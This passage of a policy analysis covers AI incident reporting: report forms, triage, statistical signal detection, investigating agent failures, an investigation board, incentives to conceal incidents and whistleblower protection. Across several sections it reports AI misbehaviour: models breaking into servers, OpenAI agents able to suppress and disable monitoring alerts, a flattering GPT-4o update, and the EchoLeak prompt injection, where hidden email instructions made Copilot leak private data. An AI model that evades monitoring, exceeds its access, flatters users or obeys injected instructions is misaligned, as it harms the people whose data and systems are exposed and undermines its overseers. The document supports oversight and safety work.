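Leaving out the questions about settings and tools can mislead investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025. Somebody had changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. If a report had given only the model's version, investigators would have looked for the cause in the model, which hadn't changed.

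*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD, CSET and EU forms and presents a new one. The new form requires the name and version of every AI system involved and has an optional field for autonomy and connected tools. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, so an analyst doesn't mistake a guess for a measurement. An incident number links the first report to later ones. The new form is the most useful of the forms for analysis but, like the others, it has no field for logs.

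A company that is still trying to stop an incident can't also write a technical history of it, so the first report could be brief if it gave the exact version of the system and confirmed that the company was keeping the logs. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division. A report would contain the version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log, while the developer would keep the complete records in case investigators ask for them.

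### Sorting what comes in

Suppose three reports arrive on the same morning. A developer describes a data leak that it fixed last week and attaches 30 pages of evidence. A user complains that a chatbot insulted him. A teacher writes two lines reporting that a tutoring app is giving pupils instructions for hurting themselves. The triage officer should deal with the teacher's report first, even though it has the least evidence, because the danger is severe and may be continuing, and one phone call might confirm it.

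CSET's severity factors would help the officer make that judgement. But Dixon and Frase leave designing a rating scale to later work, so two agencies could give the same incident different priorities. Sidhu and colleagues list standardising triage as an open problem. Agencies probably don't need identical scales. A shared rule for the top category, such as including any incident with a continuing threat to life, would cover the cases where inconsistent priorities matter most.

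Triage officers also shouldn't assume that an automated alert is more reliable than a complaint. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The agency should also look for duplicates at this stage. If 40 users report the same faulty answer from the same app on the same day, it should keep all 40 accounts but link them to one incident number. Conversely, according to act legal, developers that follow the EU code may group several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. An analyst who counts such a report as one incident will undercount them.

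Somebody then has to label each report by type of harm, system and apparent cause, which is slow. In 2024 only 214 entries in the AI Incident Database had labels under CSET's harm scheme, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". If an agency revises its categories, it has to relabel the old reports or give up comparing them with new ones.

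### Detecting a signal

With consistent labels, an analyst can look for signals. A standard tool in drug safety is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular problem with the same share for all other products:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here is an invented example about self-harm.

| | Reports about self-harm | Reports about anything else | Total |
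|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other models | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

Self-harm accounts for 3% of the reports on model A and 0.5% of the reports on other models, so the PRR is 6. That is high enough to justify reading all 30 reports closely. Drug-safety analysts often look into a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. The minimum matters because a single report can produce a high ratio when the total is small. If a little-used model had ten reports and one concerned self-harm, its PRR would be 20.

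Now suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation of model A and self-harm. Users who had bad experiences months ago learn that they can report them, and the self-harm reports on model A double to 60. Its 970 other reports stay the same. Self-harm now makes up 60 of 1,030 reports, or 5.8%, and the PRR rises to about 11.7, even though the model has not become more dangerous.

If the article had been about chatbots in general and had doubled the self-harm reports on every model, the PRR would have stayed close to 6. Publicity that affects all products therefore distorts the ratio much less than publicity about one. An analyst can partly check for this distortion by comparing the date of each event with the date of its report. If most of the new reports describe events from before the article, they add information about the past but don't show that the danger is growing.

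The ratio can also hide a problem. Suppose model A has an outage and 2,000 users complain about it. The 30 self-harm reports would then be 1% of 3,000 reports, and the PRR would fall from 6 to 2 although nothing about self-harm had changed. An analyst should leave out complaints like these before calculating the PRR.

Above all, a PRR is not a rate of harm, because it divides by the number of reports rather than the number of users. Suppose model A has 60 million users and the other models have 200 million between them. Both groups then file one self-harm report for every 2 million users, and the PRR is still 6 only because model A's users seldom report anything else. If model A had 5 million users and the same reports, its rate of self-harm reports would be 12 times the others', but the PRR would still be 6.

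Usage figures would let an analyst tell these situations apart. The best denominator would be the number of conversations of a similar kind, since a companion app may attract more people in distress than a coding assistant does. Even then, the result would be the rate at which people report self-harm, which would match the actual rate only if every case were reported. A high reporting rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but not to ban it.

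### Working out the cause

Investigators usually begin by trying to reproduce the failure. With an AI model this takes many attempts, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, ten attempts have a 90% chance of missing it, and a hundred have a 37% chance. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 300 attempts. A company that says it "could not reproduce" a failure should say how many times it tried.

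The attempts must also match the original conditions, so investigators need the same version, prompts and *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. For an agent, they may also need the web pages it read and the state of its tools, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Websites change, so some of these tests are impossible without a saved copy.

Investigators sometimes cannot test the model involved in an incident because the developer has withdrawn it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so an outside researcher who heard about it later had nothing to test. Even OpenAI, with full access, found the cause hard to identify. Ezell and colleagues quote its explanation that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have made the model flattering when combined. With a detailed record of the changes to each version, investigators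 would at least know which combinations to test. Developers should also keep a working copy of any version they withdraw because of an incident.

Deleted conversations are a bigger obstacle. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A victim who took six weeks to file a report could easily find the conversation already deleted. The EU code requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but that doesn't help if a company deleted the records before it knew of the incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise with privacy, since companies would still delete most conversations on the normal schedule.

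#### Model, product and user

Many incidents have several causes, but each party has an interest in naming only one. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes a customer last year's mortgage rate, and she buys a house relying on that rate. The bank blames the model. The developer says the bank loaded an old rate table, and both say the customer should have checked.

Investigators can test some of these claims by changing one thing at a time. If the error disappears when they load the current table, the bank's data was a cause. If other models given the old table warn that it is out of date, the developer could also have prevented the error. How careful the customer should have been is a legal question that these tests can't settle.

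The OECD form helps by letting reporters select several links between the system and the incident. It distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and a failure to act, and separates errors by the developer, the operator and the user. One of its examples shows how choosing a label can end an inquiry too early. A self-driving car starts to change lanes to avoid a collision, and the driver, who hasn't seen the danger, stops the lane change. Perset and colleagues classify this as user error. An investigator should still ask whether a clear dashboard warning would have prevented the error, because a manufacturer can improve a dashboard much more easily than it can change how every driver behaves.

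### Investigating an agent

An agent can fail in more places than a chatbot because it takes many steps and uses other people's software. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework based partly on aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the airline's practices down to the pilot's mistake. Under their framework, investigators would look for three kinds of factor.

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent: the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt, and the *scaffolding*, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools.
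- Contextual factors belong to the particular job: an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or a web page with false or malicious content.
- Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. The term is a label for behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could make Copilot leak private information by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

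The system factor was scaffolding that did not filter out the malicious instructions or stop confidential information from reaching an outsider. The contextual factor was the malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognized that they weren't the user's and followed them anyway.

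The remedy is better detection if the model can't recognise hidden instructions, but training on whose instructions take priority if it recognises and obeys them. Investigators would need the log of what Copilot read and did, along with the model's written reasoning, to find out which error occurred. They would also need Microsoft's records of the fix to judge whether it blocked this kind of attack or only this email. None of that was public. Even the written reasoning wouldn't settle the question, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its actions.

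Anthropic did have records of its models' break-ins, and those records show why investigators shouldn't stop at the first cause they find. Fixing the configuration mistake would keep the models off the internet, but they would still be ready to attack targets that looked real, and the problem would return the next time an agent had more access than its developer intended.

The framework is a good checklist of things to investigate, but Ezell and colleagues don't test whether two investigators using it on the same incident reach the same conclusion. An agency could test this cheaply by giving several teams the same logs and comparing their conclusions, and should do so before relying on statistics about the causes of incidents.

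### An independent board

Developers hold most of the evidence about AI incidents, and they may also have the most to lose from an investigation. When OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack, it chose which 18 days they could review. Dixon and Frase therefore want an independent agency, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant AI incidents. They made the same proposal earlier in CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*.

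Such a board would look for information that reports rarely include. It could investigate how heavily staff relied on the system, which safeguards were in place and why they failed, how many people the system had exposed to the danger, and whether the same thing had happened before unnoticed.

The most practical objection to a new investigation board is that it may not find qualified people. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators often lack the expertise to investigate AI incidents in depth, and the board would have to compete with the companies it investigates to hire engineers. It could borrow specialists from universities and testing organisations for individual cases, with strict rules on conflicts of interest, but it would still need a core of permanent staff.

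Investigations may also be too slow. The investigation of the fatal Uber crash took 20 months, and a developer might replace its model several times during an inquiry that long. A board would have to publish urgent recommendations within weeks and the full explanation later. That explanation would still be useful, because faults in training or supervision can carry over from one model to the next.

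Some harms also don't suit this kind of inquiry. If a hiring system rejects slightly too many older applicants, investigators would need statistics on thousands of decisions, because no single moment would explain the harm. An existing equality regulator may be better at obtaining those statistics. In health or transport, a new board could interfere with officials already investigating the same event.

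Finally, a board would have to keep many details secret to protect users' privacy and companies' security, so the public would have to trust conclusions it couldn't check. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly to an oversight body, which would only partly solve the problem.

The case for a board is still strong for a few severe or puzzling incidents a year, especially those that involve several companies, but only if the board has a legal right to see companies' logs.

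### Staff and money

In April 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a rule on mandatory cyber-incident reports and estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for government. It expected about 210,000 reports in that time, or roughly $5,700 of public money per report.

At that price, an AI agency that received 500 reports a year would need a little under $3 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because even a small scheme has to pay for a secure portal, a duty officer and legal advice. Investigations would add to the cost. If each one took six people three months, ten a year would require 15 full-time investigators.

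The mix of staff matters as much as the number. Triage requires people who can judge urgency and talk to a frightened caller, and signal detection requires statisticians. Investigation requires people who can work out why an agent ignored its instructions, and they are scarce and expensive. If an agency spends its whole budget on the reporting portal, it will have nobody to interpret the reports it collects.

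#### Using AI to read the reports

AI can do part of this work. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed automatically extracting and processing information from reports, and today's language models can also translate reports, find duplicates and suggest labels. Sidhu and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models inferred possible causes from written reports. These inferences can give an investigator ideas, but a model that has read only a short description may suggest a convincing cause without any evidence for it.

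Even a fairly accurate classifier can distort the statistics. In the example with a PRR of 6, a classifier that correctly flags 90% of the self-harm reports and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 37 of the 1,000 reports on model A. Among the 20,000 reports on the other models, it would flag 90 real cases and 199 false ones, or 289 in total. The PRR would drop to about 2.5, and an analyst might dismiss the signal.

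The remedy is for staff to read every report the model flags, about 326 instead of 21,000. Once they remove the false positives, the PRR returns to 6, even though the model still misses a tenth of the real cases. Staff should also read a random sample of the unflagged reports, in case the model consistently misses a particular kind, such as reports in another language.

An agency that lets an AI system read public submissions is also exposed to the same kind of attack as EchoLeak, since anyone could hide instructions in a report. The system should therefore have no power to delete reports, close cases or send messages. The agency should also avoid depending on one developer's model to sort complaints about that developer.

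### Acting on a finding

Several plans for AI reporting include little about what should happen once someone has established a cause. Perset and colleagues state that their framework gives no guidance on preventive or corrective action. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the response as one of the choices a system's designers must make. The main options are a warning, a correction, a recall and a new rule.

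A warning is the quickest response, and the agency can send one before it is certain of the cause. If an agent is deleting customers' files, other businesses can restrict its access while engineers investigate. The warning should name the affected version, describe the circumstances, and tell readers what to do. Developers should keep a current list of the businesses that use each model so that warnings reach them.

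A correction can change the model, the system prompt, the scaffolding or the way staff use the product. Someone should check that it works. If a failure used to happen in 1% of runs, ten runs without it are almost no evidence that the correction worked, but 300 are fairly good evidence. The checks should also cover side effects, because training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too.

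Software can make some corrections by itself. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an incident during an agent's work, contains it, repairs the damage and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The researchers tested it on agents that write code, operate a computer or control a physical body, and people judged whether each response had succeeded. In some cases the damage was irreversible. This kind of tool could deal with small failures much faster than an agency can. But if it repairs thousands of them without reporting them, the developer may never notice a fault that affects many customers, so the tool should at least count its repairs.

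A recall means withdrawing a version from use. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to do this within hours by restoring the previous version. If customers have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a replacement and ask them to switch. A recall can also cause harm. For example, a hospital that has built its appointment system on a model needs time to move to another. The agency should therefore check what depends on a model before ordering its withdrawal, unless the danger is immediate.

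A new rule makes sense when the same fault appears at several companies, or when a company could lawfully repeat it. For threats to national security, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would also have a company notify a government agency, which would then help amend the company's own security and safety procedures. The proposal follows the model of civil aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms. The agency would gain influence over the remedy, but officials who helped write a procedure may be slow to admit that it has failed, so someone else should review it after the next incident.

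Whatever the remedy, the agency should record who has to act and by what date, and then check that they did. The EU's draft form for high-risk systems supports this kind of follow-up by requiring the company to state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment since the incident and whether the assessment is still adequate. If the company concludes that the event wasn't reportable, it has to explain why. An agency should keep those explanations alongside its confirmed findings, because an event that looks harmless by itself may look more serious when a third company reports the same thing.

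## Why reports go missing and what would bring them in

In medicine, agencies receive only a small fraction of the reports they should. Most doctors who fail to report a drug reaction are unsure of the rules or short of time. A large AI developer has lawyers to read the rules and staff to fill in the form, so if it doesn't report an incident it knows about, it more likely expected reporting to do it more harm than staying silent.

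### How many reports go missing

Measuring under-reporting takes a second, more thorough count of the same events. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, each report stands for between five and six reactions, while at 98% it stands for 50. An agency therefore can't correct its totals by multiplying them by a standard factor.

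Drug reactions often go unreported even when they are serious. In five studies of general practice, the median share of serious reactions that went unreported was 80%, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and only 4% were reported to its monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, however, doctors reported almost 72% of severe skin reactions.

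VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccine adverse events, does better with distinctive events. It captured an estimated 47% of the bowel blockages that followed rotavirus vaccination and 68% of the rare polio cases that followed the oral polio vaccine. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, estimates ranged from 13% to 76% depending on the vaccine.

A legal duty to report reduces underreporting but doesn't eliminate it. Since 2015, US employers have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within 24 hours if a work injury leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The agency received 10,388 reports in the first year. After looking at workers' compensation claims, it thought perhaps half or more of severe injuries were still going unreported.

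In 2022, the FBI spent seven months inside the network of Hive, a gang that locked victims' computers and demanded ransoms, and found that only about 20% of the victims had reported the attacks to law enforcement. Many of them probably had no duty to report.

Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The drug studies are a poor guide because they mostly concern large numbers of doctors filing voluntarily, while the state laws on frontier models bind a handful of companies. An agency could still use the studies' method by listing the incidents it learned of from victims, lawsuits and the press, then checking how many the responsible company had already reported. The result would probably overstate the share of incidents that companies report, because they have the most reason to report those that are about to become public.

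### Four ways to lose a report

A report can fail to arrive because nobody noticed the event, the person who noticed it didn't know they had to report it, filing was too much trouble, or somebody decided to keep quiet. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of what stops health professionals from reporting. Ignorance came up in 86% of the studies, a category that included failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing where to send a report and believing that only serious reactions count. Lack of time or motivation came up in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals there didn't know how to report.

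The percentages in the larger review are shares of studies rather than of people. In the studies that mentioned each reason, an average of 38% of respondents cited ignorance, 33% lack of time or motivation, and 20% legal fears. The surveys may understate fear, because it is easier to admit forgetting a form than hiding a mistake. One survey had a response rate of 16%, and people who don't answer surveys may well not file reports either. Training increased reporting, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect faded, so agencies would have to repeat the training.

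In AI, as in medicine, the best way to get missing reports depends on why they are missing. Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins, so no fine would have produced an earlier report. A clinic whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may never have heard of California's emergency agency, so a reporting link inside the product would help it more than the threat of a penalty. A shorter form would help a shop owner who gives up halfway through a long one.

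Penalties and legal protection matter when a company knows about an incident, understands the rule and still doesn't report it. Uber did this in 2016, after hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers. The company paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told neither the public nor the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating an earlier breach. New management disclosed the theft a year later. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstruction.

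### When silence looks cheaper

In a simple model, a company that knows about an incident reports it if

C < p × (F + L)

Here C is the expected cost of reporting, p is the chance that somebody else exposes the incident, F is the penalty for failing to report it, and L is the added liability, including lawsuits and lost customers, if the incident comes out anyway.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $4 million: $0.5 million for staff and lawyers, $1 million in government penalties for the incident itself, and $2.5 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out. It would then pay a $1 million penalty, the maximum under SB 53, and lose another $9 million, partly because juries and customers punish a cover-up. The expected cost of silence is 20% of $10 million, or $2 million, so the company saves an average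 of $2 million by not reporting.

| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | $2m | No |
| Safe harbour from government penalties | $3m | $2m | No |
| Safe harbour that also removes $1.5m of lawsuits | $1.5m | $2m | Yes |
| Penalty for silence rises to $10m | $4m | $3.8m | No |
| Penalty for silence rises to $15m | $4m | $4.8m | Yes |
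| Chance of exposure rises to 50% | $4m | $5m | Yes |
| Safe harbour from government penalties, $5m penalty for silence and 30% chance of exposure | $3m | $4.2m | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they help in judging what legislators have done. During negotiations on SB 53, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In this example, the original maximum would have fallen just short, and the final one makes little difference. New York's legislature first passed penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offences, but later accepted lower ones. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced that month to create a voluntary federal reporting system. In a voluntary system F is zero, so reporting depends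 on how much it costs and how likely exposure is.

The chance of exposure is the most powerful of the three levers because it multiplies everything on the right-hand side. If that chance were 1%, the company in the example would report only if the penalty exceeded $391 million. After Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, OpenAI was unlikely to stay anonymous, and it soon came forward.

The model doesn't fully explain why OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, which Services Australia hadn't noticed. By then other incidents had made the company's agents a public issue, and it was reviewing their past runs. Staff may also think disclosure is right, or the company may want a reputation for candour before the next incident.

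#### Disclosure as evidence

Developers already face legal risk from what they disclose. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI draws on the company's own disclosures, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, along with a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the attorney general calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Because of this case, a company lawyer might well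 advise the next developer to publish less.

But the state also objects to what OpenAI kept back, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Neither side has tested its account in court. If companies that disclose partially face consequences both for what they reveal and for what they withhold, some will disclose everything and others nothing, and the law should make full disclosure the less burdensome choice.

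A heavy penalty for hiding known incidents also gives companies a reason not to look for them, which strengthens the case for requiring companies to monitor for incidents as well as report them.

### Making reports cheaper

#### Safe harbours and victims

A *safe harbour* reduces or waives penalties for companies that report. The US Environmental Protection Agency has one for companies that find their own violations, report them within 21 days and correct them. The agency waives much of the fine but can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

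In the example, a safe harbour from government penalties doesn't change the company's decision, because most of the cost of reporting comes from lawsuits and lost customers. Shielding the company from $1.5 million of lawsuits does change it, but the people harmed by the incident would go without that money.

US competition law has a better compromise. The first member of a cartel to confess can escape criminal charges. If it then helps the victims' lawyers, it owes the victims only their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. An AI law could similarly require a developer that reports promptly to pay full compensation but not punitive damages. It could also stop lawyers from using the report as evidence but still give them access to the logs and other records. The aviation regulator's bargain with pilots works much the same way.

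#### Confidentiality and the public

Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging by preventing some of the bad publicity. It also keeps people from learning about problems with a product they use every day, as happened with the FDA's old summary reports on medical devices.

Both aims are easier to meet if a scheme decides what to share, and when, according to who needs the information. If an agent breaks into an organisation's systems, that organisation needs to know at once, even if the developer objects. Other developers need to know how the failure happened, but not necessarily whose model was involved. The public could get an anonymised account once the developer has fixed the problem or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Without the fixed period, a company could keep an incident secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

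Some details should stay secret for longer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, industry groups told California's legislators that a state file of companies' internal risk assessments could attract criminals and foreign governments. That is a good reason to protect the file and omit working instructions for an attack, but not to withhold the fact that an attack occurred. Bommasani and colleagues similarly distinguish general information about risks, which can be public, from specific vulnerabilities, which should go first to those who can fix them.

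### Making silence more expensive

#### Penalties and defensive reports

A company that fears a large fine may report every minor fault, or have lawyers write a report so carefully that it says almost nothing. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised a related objection to SB 53, arguing that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

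Their request makes sense for a company that files on time and gets a date or a figure wrong, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a company that doesn't file at all. That company could wait to see whether anyone exposed the incident, then file within 60 days of being caught and pay nothing, so F in the model would fall to zero. A law could instead forgive honest errors in a report but punish deliberate silence heavily. SB 53 already lets the size of the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, so a court could make this distinction, although the $1 million cap limits how much the penalties can differ.

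This would also reduce defensive reporting, because a company unsure whether an event qualifies could send a short notice without worrying that a mistake would be expensive. The agency would still receive some trivial notices, but each would take only minutes to read.

#### Anonymous channels and false reports

An anonymous channel lets employees report incidents that their company won't. But a rival or an angry former employee could use it to report a made-up incident, and the agency couldn't contact them to check. Aviation's confidential reporting avoids this problem because NASA collects the pilot's name, so it can follow up, and then returns it to the pilot.

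An online inbox can do much the same for people who won't give a name. The reporter receives a code and uses it to log in and answer the agency's questions. People can also use the inbox to file false reports, so the agency should treat an anonymous report as a reason to ask questions and never as enough for a fine or a public accusation. A claim that an AI agent deleted a customer's files on a particular day is easy to check against the company's logs. If the agency has no right to see those logs, it can't confirm a true report or clear a falsely accused company.

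### What the US government can make a company say

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. Courts are most tolerant of rules that require businesses to state facts about their own products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed required disclosures in advertising if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial", are reasonably related to the government's aim and don't impose an undue burden.

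Two decisions from 2024 show how an AI reporting law could be vulnerable to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report to the state how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court objected to a rule that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments would have gone to the state and not to the public. Keeping reports confidential therefore doesn't solve the problem on its own.

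A report that a particular model entered a particular server on 18 June is a statement of fact, much like a drug company's report of a reaction. Under SB 53, a developer must also explain why an incident qualifies. If the incident involved deception, the developer would have to explain how it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a prediction that experts might well dispute. A developer would have a better argument against making that prediction than against describing the event.

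Legislators can reduce the risk by asking companies to report what happened and leaving the agency to interpret it. They could also copy the drug rule, which lets a company report a reaction while denying that its product caused it. That would make the report less controversial in court and, in the simple model, cheaper to file.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can expose an incident that no outsider has noticed. Suppose 50 people at a company know about an incident, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is about 39%, just below the 40% at which the company in the earlier example would report. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells rises to about 64%. Real chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence one another, but a small change in how safe people feel can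 still make a report much more likely.

Ordinary US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter in June 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

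#### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 goes further than the ordinary law. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The text that AGORA reproduces also forbids contracts that prevent such disclosures.

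In court, the employee only has to show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because employers rarely write down that they fired somebody for complaining. A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees.

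Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter, except any about themselves.

The protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. An engineer in another role who happens to find a problem has to rely on the ordinary law. Second, it covers disclosures only to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. This part of the law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

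The industry groups objected that "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective and that a law tied to illegal acts would be clearer. It would be clearer, but it would protect almost nobody who warned about a dangerous model before legislators had written a rule against it.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 was about those unprotected conversations with outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was its technical contact with METR.

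OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not publicly said what the breach was, citing its usual practice of keeping employment matters private.

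The researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them were pretexts and that they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang says she was told it was because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, and she says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

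*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI was investigating a leak about its models' design. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher on the app Signal. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with its Hugging Face investigation, denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

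Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company can have a real leak to investigate and also be glad to lose its critics. If the researchers sued under SB 53, their conversations with METR probably wouldn't count as protected disclosures, but concerns they raised with managers might. OpenAI would then have to produce convincing evidence of the misconduct it has so far described only in general terms.

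The effect on reporting doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak says that former colleagues now fear talking to outside organisations and raising safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff, but the dismissals are unlikely to have made them more willing to speak up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the three asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help under either account, because employees who know what they may share are less likely to leak secrets by accident or to keep quiet about a danger because they fear for their jobs.

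Congress could close some of the gaps in California's law. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect former employees and contractors as well as current employees. They could report security weaknesses and a company's failure to respond to specific dangers, even if there was no catastrophic risk. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

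### The burden on small companies

Filing a report is usually cheap, but deciding whether to file can cost far more. The federal road safety agency's estimates for automated vehicles work out at about two hours and $250 per report. If a lawyer charges $500 an hour and spends 20 hours determining whether an event meets the definition, the company pays $10,000 before it starts the report. A large developer can easily afford that, but it is a significant expense for a company with ten employees. Clear definitions would probably save small companies more than exemptions would, since a company also has to pay somebody to find out whether an exemption applies.

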